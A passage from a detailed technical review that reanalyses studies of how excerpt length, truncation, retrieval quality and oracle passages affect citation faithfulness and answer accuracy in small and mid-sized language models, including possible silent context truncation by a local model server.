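The equal scores at 1,500 characters are also weak evidence of a common limit. Faithfulness starts lower with gold sources and rises faster, so the two lines could be crossing there. In HHEM's scores, they cross at about 1,200 characters and then move apart. The main judge's interval for the gap, from −0.05 to 0.05, includes HHEM's gap of 0.038.

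Chaganti also argues that the runs with gold sources show the shortfall "is not a raw capacity gap". The experiment can't show this, because it includes no larger model. A small model that makes many mistakes even when given the right text would produce the same 42%.

Patel and colleagues ran a related comparison with larger models, changing the search tool or supplying important references directly. They measured the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. When Claude Opus 4 wrote the sections, the share was 0.944 with arXiv search and 0.955 with gold papers from arXiv. When Llama-4-Scout wrote them, the shares were 0.674 and 0.658. This fits Chaganti's finding that using the gold sources makes little difference to faithfulness.

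The search tool mattered much more. With the web search service Tavily, the scores dropped to 0.711 for Claude and 0.442 for Llama. The tools return different kinds of text, and Patel and colleagues did not control for how much of it the model saw, so the cause is unclear. But the results suggest that faithfulness can depend on more than whether a source is gold or retrieved.

### Part of an abstract, or all of it

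A range of 400 to 1,500 characters is narrow for a research paper. Chaganti's own abstract is about 1,500 characters. Its first 400 introduce the topic without giving any results, and its first 800 include the statement that exposure sets faithfulness but not the numbers. Someone summarising the paper from the first 400 characters would have to guess at findings that a reader of all 1,500 could simply restate.

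Abstracts differ in how soon they reach their results. In the abstract of Patel and colleagues, the main result comes just before the 1,500-character mark. Still, the experiment probably shows mainly that a model cites a paper more faithfully when it sees the whole abstract rather than only the beginning. That is useful and the fix is easy, but the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with 5,000 or 20,000 characters of each paper.

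The collection lacks full text for 406 documents (38%), so a longer excerpt from one of these could never include any of the paper's body. The snippet stored with each abstract may add nothing, because in the benchmark data Chaganti used to build the collection, the snippet field holds part of an abstract from a search results page.

Chaganti points out that length and position change together because every excerpt starts at the beginning of the document. Comparing excerpts of equal length from the beginning, the middle, or random places in the paper would separate the two. If 1,500 characters from the middle helped much less than the first 1,500, the benefit would come from the abstract rather than the amount of text.

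The type of task also matters. Related-work sections usually describe a paper in a sentence or two, and an abstract is well suited to that. A question about a method detail or a number in a table could need a passage much deeper in the paper, so even a complete abstract might not help.

### Coverage also depends on exposure

Chaganti describes trustworthy coverage as nearly flat in exposure. The results for the shortest and longest excerpts do not fit that description well:

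| | 400 characters | 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources | 0.179 | 0.222 |
| Gold sources | 0.225 | 0.328 |

Longer excerpts alone raised coverage from 0.179 to 0.222, and gold sources alone raised it to 0.225, so the two changes were about equally effective over the range tested. With retrieved sources, the gain of 0.043 from longer excerpts was significant in the paper's own paired test (p < 0.001). With gold sources, longer excerpts raised coverage by almost half.

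Under the formula, coverage has to rise if faithfulness rises and gold recall stays the same. With retrieved sources, gold recall stayed flat at 0.39 to 0.40. Chaganti is right that longer excerpts did not lead the model to cite more of the right sources, but coverage also depends on faithfulness.

The reported coverage is slightly lower than the product of the averages in the table. With gold sources at 1,500 characters, 0.580 × 0.604 is 0.350, but the reported coverage is 0.328. Chaganti probably multiplied the two scores for each report before averaging. If so, reports that cited a larger share of their gold sources tended to be less faithful, which would mean that citing more of the right sources makes it harder to support every claim.

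### How many sources did the model receive?

In the runs with gold sources, the model cited only 60% to 63% of them, but in the runs with retrieved sources, it cited more than 90% of the gold sources that the retriever had found. The first rate may be lower because the model did not receive all the gold sources in those runs. Chaganti does not say how many sources went into each prompt.

The agent's context window has room for only 11 to 15 excerpts of 1,500 characters alongside the report and the instructions, but the average task has 17.7 gold sources and the largest has 35. Either the agent left some sources out, or the prompt was too long in many of the tasks.

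The model appears to have cited a similar number of sources per report in all eight runs. Multiplying gold recall by 17.7 gives about 11 cited sources per report in the runs with gold sources. In the runs with retrieved sources, 66% to 69% of the cited sources were gold, and the same calculation gives 10 or 11. These are rough estimates based on averages. The similarity could mean that the agent always supplied about a dozen sources, or that the model tends to cite about ten regardless of how many it gets.

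Overflow seems less likely. An overflowing prompt would lose more sources as the excerpts got longer, but gold recall fell only from 0.625 to 0.604.

If the number of sources was fixed, most of the missing 40% would be due to the size of the prompt, not the model's choices. The same limit could also be reducing retrieval recall, because a list of 12 documents cannot contain 17 gold sources. Better search would then help less than Chaganti expects unless the list also got longer, which would require a larger context window or shorter excerpts.

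The results at 1,500 characters allow an estimate of how much coverage could improve:

| Case | Gold recall | Faithfulness | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources, as observed | 0.396 | 0.581 | 0.222 |
| Same retrieval, perfect support | 0.396 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Perfect retrieval, same utilization | 0.92 | 0.581 | 0.53 |
| Gold sources, as observed | 0.604 | 0.580 | 0.328 |
| Gold sources, perfect support | 0.604 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

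The runs with gold sources test perfect retrieval, and their coverage reached only 0.328. If the model had kept citing 92% of the gold sources it received, coverage would have reached 0.53, and perfect retrieval would look like the better improvement. But the share cited fell to 60%, which accounts for most of the shortfall.

With the existing retriever, perfect support would raise coverage to 0.40, which is more than the model achieved with the gold sources. No real system will reach perfect support, so 0.40 is an upper bound. Still, supporting more claims or citing more of the supplied sources would raise coverage, as would better retrieval.

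### How much of each source did the judge receive?

Chaganti defines faithfulness by comparing a claim with "its cited source", which suggests that the judge received all the stored text. But the paper does not say so explicitly, and the judge may have received only the excerpt given to the generator. If so, the judge received more text whenever the generator did, and some of the gain in faithfulness could be an artefact of that.

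Because the main judge keeps the best score from any window, every additional window is another chance for a high score, including a mistaken one. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an unsupported claim in 5% of windows, and that these errors are independent. With *n* windows, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for one window and 19% for four. Now take a report in which 40% of the cited claims really are supported, and assume that the judge accepts all of those. It would score 0.43 with one window and 0.51 with four, although not a word of the report had changed. These numbers are invented, but an increase of that size would be more than half the gain that Chaganti found with retrieved sources.

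Laban and colleagues, who devised this way of scoring, warn that it is "highly sensitive to extrema". They also built a version that sorts all of a sentence's scores into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each. Because that version depends less on any single window, it would be a reasonable check on this experiment.

If the judge always received the full stored text, this problem would not explain the gain, because it would make the scores somewhat too high in every run. A complete paper has many windows. For the 406 documents without full text, the scores could be too low. Patel and colleagues found that judging human-written sections against only titles and abstracts understated their support, so they used a small manual check for those sections instead.

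The second judge, the open version of HHEM, misses too many unsupported claims to settle the matter. In *Hallucination Detection*, Vectara, which makes HHEM, compares the open version that Chaganti used with a newer one that it sells. Vectara has a commercial reason to emphasise the open version's faults, but the faults are large. On one set of news summaries, the open version caught at most 38% of the unsupported ones. Vectara also divided a set of answers to questions by source length, at 1,024 and 1,536 characters, and the open version caught fewer unsupported answers as the sources got longer.

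Those lengths are close to the ones in Chaganti's experiment. If HHEM received only the excerpts, it may have missed more errors when the excerpts were longer, which would raise measured faithfulness even without a real improvement. However, on a set of meeting transcripts, HHEM became more accurate with longer sources.

A simple test would be to rejudge the reports written from 400 characters of each source, first with 1,500 characters and then with the full text. If their faithfulness scores hardly changed, the gain would be real. Chaganti kept the reports' claims and their grades, so the model would not have to write new reports.

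### The sentences that nobody scored

The faithfulness score excludes uncited sentences, which make up more than half of the total in every run. Human authors cite much more often in this kind of writing. The human-written sections that Patel and colleagues collected average at least one citation per sentence, although some sentences have several and others have none.

If each cited claim is one sentence, the table gives a rough estimate of the share of all sentences that have a citation the judge accepted. With gold sources, this share rises from 13% at 400 characters to 24% at 1,500. With retrieved sources, which a real agent would have, it rises only from 22% to 27%. That gain of about 5 points is smaller than the 13.5-point gain in faithfulness, partly because the model left slightly more sentences uncited when the excerpts were longer.

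The second figure probably matters more to a reader who wants to know whether the whole report can be trusted. It is pessimistic because every uncited sentence counts as a failure. The supported-claim rate would be fairer, but it requires someone to decide which uncited sentences needed a citation, and Chaganti did not measure it.

### Stated limits and follow-up

Chaganti acknowledges many of the study's limits. It uses one model, one collection of research papers and one random seed. The intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between repeated runs of the same task, so the match at 1,500 characters might not hold with another seed. Neither judge has been compared with human readers on this material. The gold lists reflect the citation choices of the papers' authors, who could have cited other sources with equal justification. Chaganti also did not try a better retriever, so the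 second half of the advice remains untested.

The collection includes the 63 original papers, and each research question is the title and abstract of one of them. Chaganti does not mention whether the search excluded the original paper. If it did not, that paper should be an almost perfect search result for its own question. The model could then cite it for claims that merely repeat the question, and the judge would accept them. This might help explain why retrieved sources did better than gold sources at 400 characters.

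The paper says that the scripts and the grades for each claim have been released, but also that the code and data will be released "upon publication". As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public repository, replication or follow-up study.

At 45 seconds per task, replicating all eight runs would take a little over six hours on the same laptop, and ten random seeds would take less than three days. Patel and colleagues have since built a larger set of 200 tasks that includes physics, biology and economics. Running the experiment on those tasks would show whether the result holds outside computer science. The most informative addition would be a run with much longer excerpts and a larger context window. If faithfulness stayed near 0.58 with several thousand characters of each source, showing this model more text would not be the way to make its citations more faithful.

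## Experiments that hide the same evidence in more text

Chaganti's model cited more faithfully when its excerpts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, but more text may not keep helping. A longer excerpt can add the sentence that supports a claim, but it also adds other text that may make that sentence harder to find. To measure that effect alone, an experimenter has to keep the evidence the same and vary only the amount of text around it.

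Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, did this with five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions under four conditions:

- the question alone, with no evidence
- the full text, with the needed passages somewhere in it
- three chunks of that text, picked by a keyword search
- the needed passages alone, which makes this an oracle condition

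Xia used three sets of questions. The 200 synthetic questions are about made-up facts that a program hid in texts of 4K to 16K tokens, so the models could not answer from memory. The other 700 come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two public collections where most answers depend on facts from several Wikipedia passages. The score is answer F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Xia also scored which passages the models cited, but not whether those passages supported what the models wrote. The experiment therefore measures whether a model finds and uses evidence, which faithfulness requires, but not faithfulness itself.

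### How much of the benefit survives

A model that answers correctly with the full text may have known the answer already. Xia therefore compares each condition *c* with the scores for no evidence and for isolated evidence:

recovered advantage = (S_c − S_no) ÷ (S_oracle − S_no).

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B averages 0.212 with no evidence and 0.793 with isolated evidence, a gain of 0.581. With the full text it scores 0.763, which retains 95% of that gain (0.551 ÷ 0.581). With the retrieved chunks it scores 0.593, which retains 66%. Xia's published figures are slightly lower, at 91% and 64%, because Xia calculates the ratio for each group of similar questions, limits it to between 0 and 1, and then averages the groups.

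The ratio means nothing where isolated evidence does not help, and for this model that rules out 9 of the 38 HotpotQA groups. Isolated evidence isn't a strict ceiling either. On the synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B did better with retrieved chunks than with the needed passages alone. The plain answer scores avoid both problems:

| Model | Synthetic: full text | Synthetic: retrieved | Synthetic: isolated | HotpotQA: full text | HotpotQA: retrieved | HotpotQA: isolated |
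|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.649 | 0.552 | 0.761 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.621 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 0.592 | 0.830 |

On the synthetic questions, every model did much better with a few chunks than with the full text. Size doesn't explain which model did best with the full text, since the 8B model had the highest score there.

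The order reverses on HotpotQA, mainly because the search misses some of the passages needed to answer a question. For example, a question might ask where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives the birthplace without mentioning the film, so a keyword search on the question can easily miss the second passage. Xia's three chunks covered all the needed passages for only 54% of the questions. Sixteen chunks from a combined search by keyword and meaning did so for 80.5%, and raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.590 to 0.663, even though nearly half of the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

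When Xia added a second model to re-rank the chunks, the gap almost closed for some models. Gemma3-12B reached 0.665, against 0.668 with the full text, and Llama3.1-8B reached 0.657, against 0.649. The re-ranked scores are the best of seven settings chosen on the same questions, so they somewhat overstate performance. Still, the HotpotQA result seems to reflect weak search more than any advantage of long text.

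The two kinds of test probably also differ in length. Standard HotpotQA supplies ten short paragraphs per question, usually less than 2,000 tokens in all. If Xia kept that form, the HotpotQA "full text" is shorter than the shortest synthetic text. Xia's two extra tests fit this pattern. Full text did slightly better on the one with texts of up to 4K tokens, and retrieved chunks did better on the one with texts of 4K to 32K.

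### A curve that falls too neatly

Xia also ran 3,200 synthetic questions, varying the length of the text and placing the evidence at the midpoint of one of ten equal parts. The table gives the recovered advantage with the full text, averaged over the ten positions. The second column counts the positions that fall within the last 4,900 tokens and is not from the paper.

| Length of text | Positions in the last 4,900 tokens | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
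|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10 of 10 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.791 |
| 8K | 6 of 10 | 0.599 | 0.618 | 0.543 |
| 16K | 3 of 10 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| 32K | 1 or 2 of 10 | 0.163 | 0.150 | 0.157 |

With retrieved chunks, the Qwen models stayed at about 1.0 at every length, and Gemma stayed at about 0.84. Xia concludes that the models lose the ability to use evidence as the text around it grows.

Truncation could also explain the Qwen scores, though Xia does not consider it for the shorter texts. From 8K on, the scores roughly halve each time the text doubles in length, as would happen if the models received only the end of it. A cut that left about 4,900 tokens of text, or a little over 5,000 with the question and instructions, would produce almost exactly these scores. It would keep six of the ten positions in an 8K text and three in a 16K text. In a 32K text, it would keep the last position,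 and the one before it, about 4,915 tokens from the end, would fall right at the cutoff.

The scores by position at 32K show the same pattern. When the evidence was in any of the first eight positions, Qwen3-14B scored 0, Qwen2.5-14B at most 0.055 and Gemma3-12B at most 0.107. In the ninth position the three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, and in the last they scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75, respectively. Models that receive a long text but use it badly tend to fail differently. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that they use evidence at the beginning of a prompt more easily than evidence in the middle. In Xia's test, the models used evidence at the beginning as poorly as evidence in the middle, as if that text were missing from the prompt.

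One of Xia's results is evidence against the text having been cut off in every run. On the extra test with texts of 4K to 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B gave exactly the right answer 77% and 76% of the time with the full text. If the evidence was spread evenly and only the last 4,900 tokens had reached the models, they should have averaged about 51%. But Xia ran that test with a separate script, which could have passed different settings to the server. If it did, the result makes the steep curve look more suspicious, because the same two models could evidently use longer texts.

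A cut might also explain part of the main synthetic result. The texts in that experiment are 4K, 8K and 16K tokens long. If the three lengths were equally common, the average score based on the Qwen curves would be 0.63, which is within the five models' range of 0.51 to 0.73.

### How a local server can shorten a prompt

Xia ran the models through Ollama with a stated context window of 32,768 tokens. If that setting took effect, the 8K and 16K texts fit easily, so truncation cannot explain the scores on them. The 32K texts were at risk of truncation because the instructions and the answer also need room in the window. Xia recognized this risk and excluded those texts from the main comparison, but kept them in the length test.

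But a setting in one program does not always reach the server. OpenClaw, an agent program, sends the window size explicitly when it uses one of Ollama's two interfaces, because Ollama could otherwise fall back to 4,096 tokens without warning. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a discussion opened by joelam33-coder, the support bot for a document-search program explains that a user can set 8,192 tokens in that program and still get 4,096 from Ollama. Both are informal evidence about other programs, but they show how such a mistake could happen.

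The server silently drops the oldest messages first, so what the model loses depends on how the program divides the prompt into messages. In the source code for version 0.5.13, Ollama removes whole messages rather than parts of them, and always keeps the newest message and the system instructions. An agent that sends each source as a separate message would therefore lose the earliest sources completely.

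A model can also lose text from its context while it writes. Documentation for Ollama's code on pkg.go.dev describes a function that frees memory by deleting the oldest half of the stored history, except for a set number of tokens at the start. Another entry on the site lists an option to do this when the context window is full, instead of returning an error. If the sources and report share one window, a long draft could push out the sources it is supposed to cite, while the agent's log would still list every source as supplied.

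None of this proves that text was cut off in Xia's test. Ollama's 4,096-token default is too small to match the curve unless the texts were about a fifth shorter than their labels. The machine in Xia's records also has a graphics card with 44 GB of memory, enough for Ollama's current 32k default. Ollama reports how many prompt tokens it processed, so rerunning a few dozen of the 8K questions and comparing that count with the length of the text would probably show whether any was cut off. Until someone does this, the steep part of the curve is poor evidence about what these models can read.

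### Very small models and shortened histories

One test gives better evidence that extra text can hurt, because the experimenters cut the text on purpose. VG and PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, evaluated their company's tool for compaction, which replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary. They asked models questions about facts planted in 42 recorded agent sessions. Each model answered from the full history, from a history cut to a fixed budget, and from a compacted history within the same budget.

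| Model | Full history | Cut history | Compacted history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2B | 0.176 (32K tokens) | 0.247 (16K) | 0.335 (16K) |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 0.544 (64K tokens) | 0.515 (32K) | 0.577 (32K) |

The 1.2B model answered about 17 more of the 239 questions correctly with the cut history than with the full one, although the cut must have removed some of the answers. The extra text apparently hurt this model more than the facts in it helped. The 9B model did slightly worse with the cut history, and its gain from compaction over the full history could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

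The gains from compaction are harder to interpret than the effect of the cut. The tool also retrieved earlier evidence and placed it just before the question, so the compacted prompts were better arranged as well as shorter. The 1.2B model wrote a usable summary in only 13 of 62 attempts, and the tool used a rule-based substitute for the rest. Each small model was run only once. With an earlier prompt layout, the 1.2B model did no better with compaction than with a plain cut (0.251 against 0.255). The authors also have a product to sell, though they report these weaknesses.

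The 9B model's results depended on the kind of history. In programming sessions, compaction gave it 16 more correct answers than the full 64K history. In customer-service conversations it gave 8 fewer, but that difference was not significant. Programming logs contain a lot of repetitive output, so removing text from them may do less harm.

Long input also leaves less room for the answer. VG and PS ran a 27B reasoning model on software tasks with a context window of about 49,000 tokens. Without compaction, 102 of 200 sessions ended because the model's reasoning in a single turn used up the remaining space, while 2 ended because the history had outgrown the window. On long sessions, compaction raised the share of solved tasks from 41% to 53%. A research agent that reasons before it drafts could run out of space in the same way, well before its sources fill the window.

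### Short previews with the option to read more

An agent does not have to choose one length for every source. It can read short previews and open only the documents that look useful. Vuong and colleagues compared CORE with the tools of Tongyi DeepResearch (long passages) and OpenResearcher (short snippets) on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult questions over about 100,000 web documents. All three searched the same index. The results for the two open models are:

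| Model and tools | Correct answers | Relevant documents found | Tokens per search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi 30B, long passages | 65.7% | 68.7% | 15,259 | 5.2 |
| Tongyi 30B, short snippets | 79.9% | 84.0% | 1,447 | 20.6 |
| Tongyi 30B, CORE | 80.1% | 85.4% | 1,713 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long passages | 77.7% | 71.5% | 20,757 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short snippets | 80.7% | 75.8% | 3,022 | 6.0 |
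| Qwen3.8-27B, CORE | 87.1% | 83.2% | 3,701 | 5.1 |

Short results clearly did better, probably because the models found more of the relevant documents rather than because they read the results better. Accuracy rose roughly in step with the share of relevant documents found. For the Tongyi model, accuracy divided by that share is 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 in the three rows, and for Qwen the ratio also falls slightly. If long passages had mainly confused the models, accuracy should have risen faster than the share of documents found. Short results seem to have left room for more searches, and in CORE's case better ranking also seems to have helped find more documents.

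A breakdown of CORE's results with the Tongyi model suggests that its accuracy gains have several causes. Accuracy was 62.6% with whole passages, 70.8% with re-ranked snippets, and 80.1% once the agent could also ask for more of a source and the system removed repeated snippets. Vuong and colleagues attribute the first gain to more relevant and compact text, but re-ranking also changes which passages the agent gets. The second gain comes partly from showing the agent more text where it asked for it. Short snippets did worse than long passages on a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents, where Qwen3.8-27B answered 13 of 57 questions with snippets and 19 with long passages.

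These tests score short answers, but an older study measured citations. *WebCiteS* (Deng and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese dataset of web searches with cited summaries, found that models given full pages had a lower citation F1, which combines precision and recall, than models given only snippets. Chaganti found the opposite, but the two studies cover different ranges of text length. Chaganti compared part of an abstract with roughly a whole one, while *WebCiteS* compared a passage already chosen for the query with the full page. Models have also become much better with long inputs since 2024.

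### Where more text might stop helping

For a claim that depends on one passage, the chance of getting it right is roughly

P(the passage is in the prompt) × P(the model uses it, given that it is there).

Longer excerpts raise the first factor and may lower the second. Chaganti measured their combined effect over a short range, while Xia's synthetic test was meant to hold the first factor at 1. The product of the two factors falls once added text lowers the second by a larger proportion than it raises the first. In an invented example, doubling the excerpts raises the first factor from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers the second from 0.75 to 0.70. The product rises from 0.60 to 0.63, so the report can improve even though the model gets worse at using each passage. Another doubling changes the factors to 0.93 and 0.63, and the product falls to 0.59.

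In Xia's HotpotQA runs, giving Gemma3-12B sixteen chunks from the keyword search instead of three raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the prompt from 54% to 75%, but it also raised the share of irrelevant passages from 9% to 46%. The answer score still rose, from 0.552 to 0.622.

The curve is therefore likely to rise steeply while excerpts still lack the main findings, flatten once they include them, and eventually fall. The point where it starts to fall depends on the model. The 1.2B model was already past that point at 32K tokens, while the 9B model had no clear turning point up to 64K. The Qwen 14B models were close to perfect at 4K on simple synthetic questions, but the possible cut makes their later scores hard to use.

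Chaganti's agent could plausibly fit at most a dozen excerpts of 1,500 characters, which come to between 4,500 and 6,000 tokens. None of these length tests includes a 4B model, so the length at which Chaganti's model would start to do worse is unknown, but the 9B result suggests that it could handle several times more text. Filling a 32,768-token window with ten excerpts of 9,000 characters would be riskier, because it would leave little room for the report and could trigger the server's own truncation. Excerpts of 3,000 to 5,000 characters, with a tool for opening the rest of a source, would be safer to test next.

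## Experiments that hand the right passage to models of different sizes

A longer excerpt helps only if the model can use the decisive sentence once it is in the prompt. An oracle condition tests this by giving the model the right passage. If the model still answers wrongly, the error must come from the model rather than the search, unless the passage does not answer the question or the scoring rejects good answers. Repeating the test with models of several sizes shows whether such errors become rarer as models grow.

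Like Xia's experiment, these tests score short answers, such as a name or a date, and not the faithfulness of citations.

### Four model sizes and 756 passages

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) ran the test with 1,000 questions. Half came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and half from HotpotQA. Pandey took the passages from about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title and split into 500,000 pieces of 100 words.

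Each model first answered every question without any text. A question counted as "known" to that model if the answer was right and "unknown" otherwise. The models then answered again, once with passages from a search and once with an oracle passage. To find the oracle passages, Pandey looked for the correct answer as a string of characters in the 500,000 pieces, and found a match for 756 questions. The study covers models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters, but the main results only cover models up to 7B because the 8B model never received oracle passages.

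| Model | Known without text | Unknown, right with search | Unknown, right with oracle | Known, still right with search | Known, still right with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360M | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even with an oracle passage, the models answered at most 14.6% of the questions they had missed. The three Qwen models also lost 42% to 57% of the answers they had got right without any text. The smallest model lost all of its known answers, but it had only 11. Pandey concludes that poor use of text, rather than search, limits models of this size.

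Whether retrieval is worth having depends on how the gains and losses balance:

net change = share unknown × gain on unknown − share known × loss on known.

For the 7B model with searched passages, this gives 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a loss of 3.0 percentage points. With oracle passages, it gives 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, a gain of 4.2 points.

The shares in this calculation come from all 1,000 questions, but the gains and losses come from the 756 with an oracle passage. The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many questions lie behind each one, and the results add up to exactly the 2,588 wrong answers that Pandey counted with oracle passages. On the 756 questions alone, the numbers of right answers are:

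| Model | No text | Searched passages | Oracle passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B | 86 | 62 | 104 |
| 3B | 125 | 97 | 149 |
| 7B | 166 | 128 | 183 |

By this count, the 7B model lost 5.0 points with searched passages and gained only 2.2 with oracle ones. With the oracle passages, it gained 86 correct answers and lost 69. Splitting the questions into known and unknown makes both effects look dramatic, because accuracy starts at 100% on the known questions, where it can only fall, and at zero on the unknown ones, where it can only rise. Even a trivial change to the prompt would probably produce some gains and some losses.

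Pandey also used automatic rules to sort the wrong answers. In the largest category, "irrelevant generation", the answer has no meaningful overlap with the passage. This category accounts for all of the 360M model's errors and for 64%, 73% and 61% of the errors from the 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen models. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model called it "a large body of water". Refusals make up 20%, 7% and 24% of the Qwen models' errors. Another 7% to 8% contain all or part of the right answer, but in a form that the scoring rejects. In 8% of its errors, the 3B model named the wrong person or thing, such as Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*.

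### Do the passages answer the questions?

Pandey takes the irrelevant answers as a sign that the models ignore the passage. This interpretation depends on the passages answering the question, and there are good reasons to doubt that most of them did. The objections below are not in the paper, except where credited to Pandey.

An oracle passage only has to contain the answer string. If the question is how long the Arden bus took in December and the answer is "24 minutes", a recipe that says "bake for 24 minutes" would qualify.

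A 2% sample of articles should include the article behind a given question about 2% of the time, or for about 20 questions in 1,000. Other articles often repeat the same fact, so the number of useful passages is surely higher, but it is hard to see how it could reach 756. That number is even less plausible for HotpotQA, because most of its questions need facts from two articles and the oracle guarantees only one passage. By contrast, a string like "Denmark" or "1889" must occur in very many of the 500,000 pieces.

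The study's own search results support this. The better search method, which matches passages by meaning, had an answer in its top 20 results for 38.2% of the Natural Questions items and 30.6% of the HotpotQA items, or 344 questions in all. For the other 412 of the 756 questions, more than half, the answer string was somewhere in the collection but not in the top 20 results. Some of these will be search failures, but in many cases the passage containing the string is probably about something else.

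Refusing is the right response when a passage contains the correct name but doesn't show that it answers the question. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context. The paper counts this as an error because the passage contains the name Andrew Lloyd Webber, but does not print the passage. If the passage only listed him among the guests at a ceremony, the model was right to refuse.

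Coincidental matches would also explain why the oracle passages did nearly as much damage to known answers as the searched ones, since two sets of mostly unrelated passages would do similar harm. Pandey instead concludes that the presence of text does the harm, whatever its quality, and the difference was indeed not significant for the 1.5B and 3B models. But the oracle passages preserved more known answers at all three Qwen sizes, by 7 to 10 points, and the difference was easier to detect in the 7B model because it had more known questions.

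Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally, but reports that dropping the 15% of passages with the lowest scores changed accuracy by no more than one point for any model. The paper does not explain what the score measures. If the dropped passages had been useless and the rest good, the 7B model's accuracy on unknown questions should have risen from 14.6% to about 17.2%. Since it barely changed, the models must have done almost as well with the dropped passages as with the others. Either nearly all of the passages were good, or the score does not separate good ones from bad ones. If most passages mention the answer only incidentally, dropping 15% would still leave most of those in the test. Reading 100 of the passages would show which explanation is right.

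The scoring also somewhat understates the models' accuracy. Pandey uses exact match, which rejects "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" because the correct answer is just "Canberra". Accepting such answers would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

The four local models also ran with 4-bit weights, which may have lowered their accuracy somewhat. To rule this out, Pandey ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 questions. It scored 24.0% without text and 16.5% to 17.5% with retrieved passages, so retrieval lowered this model's accuracy too. But this test had no oracle passages, and the searches usually found nothing useful, so it doesn't show how well a 16-bit model uses the right text.

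### The same questions with real gold passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, later came close to repeating the study with better passages. This experiment also drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, scored exact matches and ran the models at 4 bits. It tested the same Qwen2.5-7B, along with Phi-4-mini (3.8B) and Llama 3.1 8B. But it used the gold passages, which the two question sets link to each question, and repeated them to fill the five passage slots in every prompt.

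With a plain instruction to use the context, the models answered 91.7% of the questions and got 56.9% of those right, or about 52% of all questions. Pandey's 7B model got 24% right with its oracle passages.

Memory explains little of the higher score. On a subset of 532 questions, the models got 12.0% right without any text and between 53% and 73% right with the gold passages. Even if they kept every answer they already knew, they got at least 47% of the other questions right with the passages, compared with 14.6% in the earlier study. The comparison is inexact because the 532 questions were easier than the rest, and because the models could decline to answer from memory, which probably hid some of what they knew. Setiawan also made the models put the answer in a separate field, which suits exact matching. Still, the two studies share the question sets, the strict scoring, the 4-bit weights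 and a model, so the passages are the most likely reason for much of the gap.

Setiawan also replaced the gold passages with similar ones that lacked the answer. Qwen2.5-7B then declined to answer at least 99% of the questions under every prompt. A model that does this would presumably also reject many coincidental passages. These models often repeated a wrong name that Setiawan had edited into a passage, so they don't simply ignore what they are given.

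A second test shows how much the scoring can matter. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran all three Qwen2.5 sizes on a Raspberry Pi, again at 4 bits. They used 100 questions from SQuAD, where people write questions while looking at a passage. For 98 of the questions, search put the right passage among the three in the prompt, so this was almost an oracle condition.

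| Model | Answer contains the right words | Answer also passes a stricter overlap test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75% | 74% |

The 3B and 7B models included the right words in their answers equally often. The 3B model failed the stricter test because its answers were longer, with a median of 12 tokens against the 7B model's 2. A long answer can include the right words and still be wrong, so the 3B model's real accuracy is probably between 31% and 75%. For 44% of these questions, the 1.5B model returned a citation marker with no answer.

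SQuAD questions tend to reuse the wording of their passages, which makes them easier than most questions a research agent faces. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a 7B model can use only one in seven of the right passages it is given.

### Sufficient context

The question of whether the text or the model is at fault predates these studies, and *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) proposed a better way to ask it. It calls a context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, and a context that supports a wrong answer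 still counts as sufficient.

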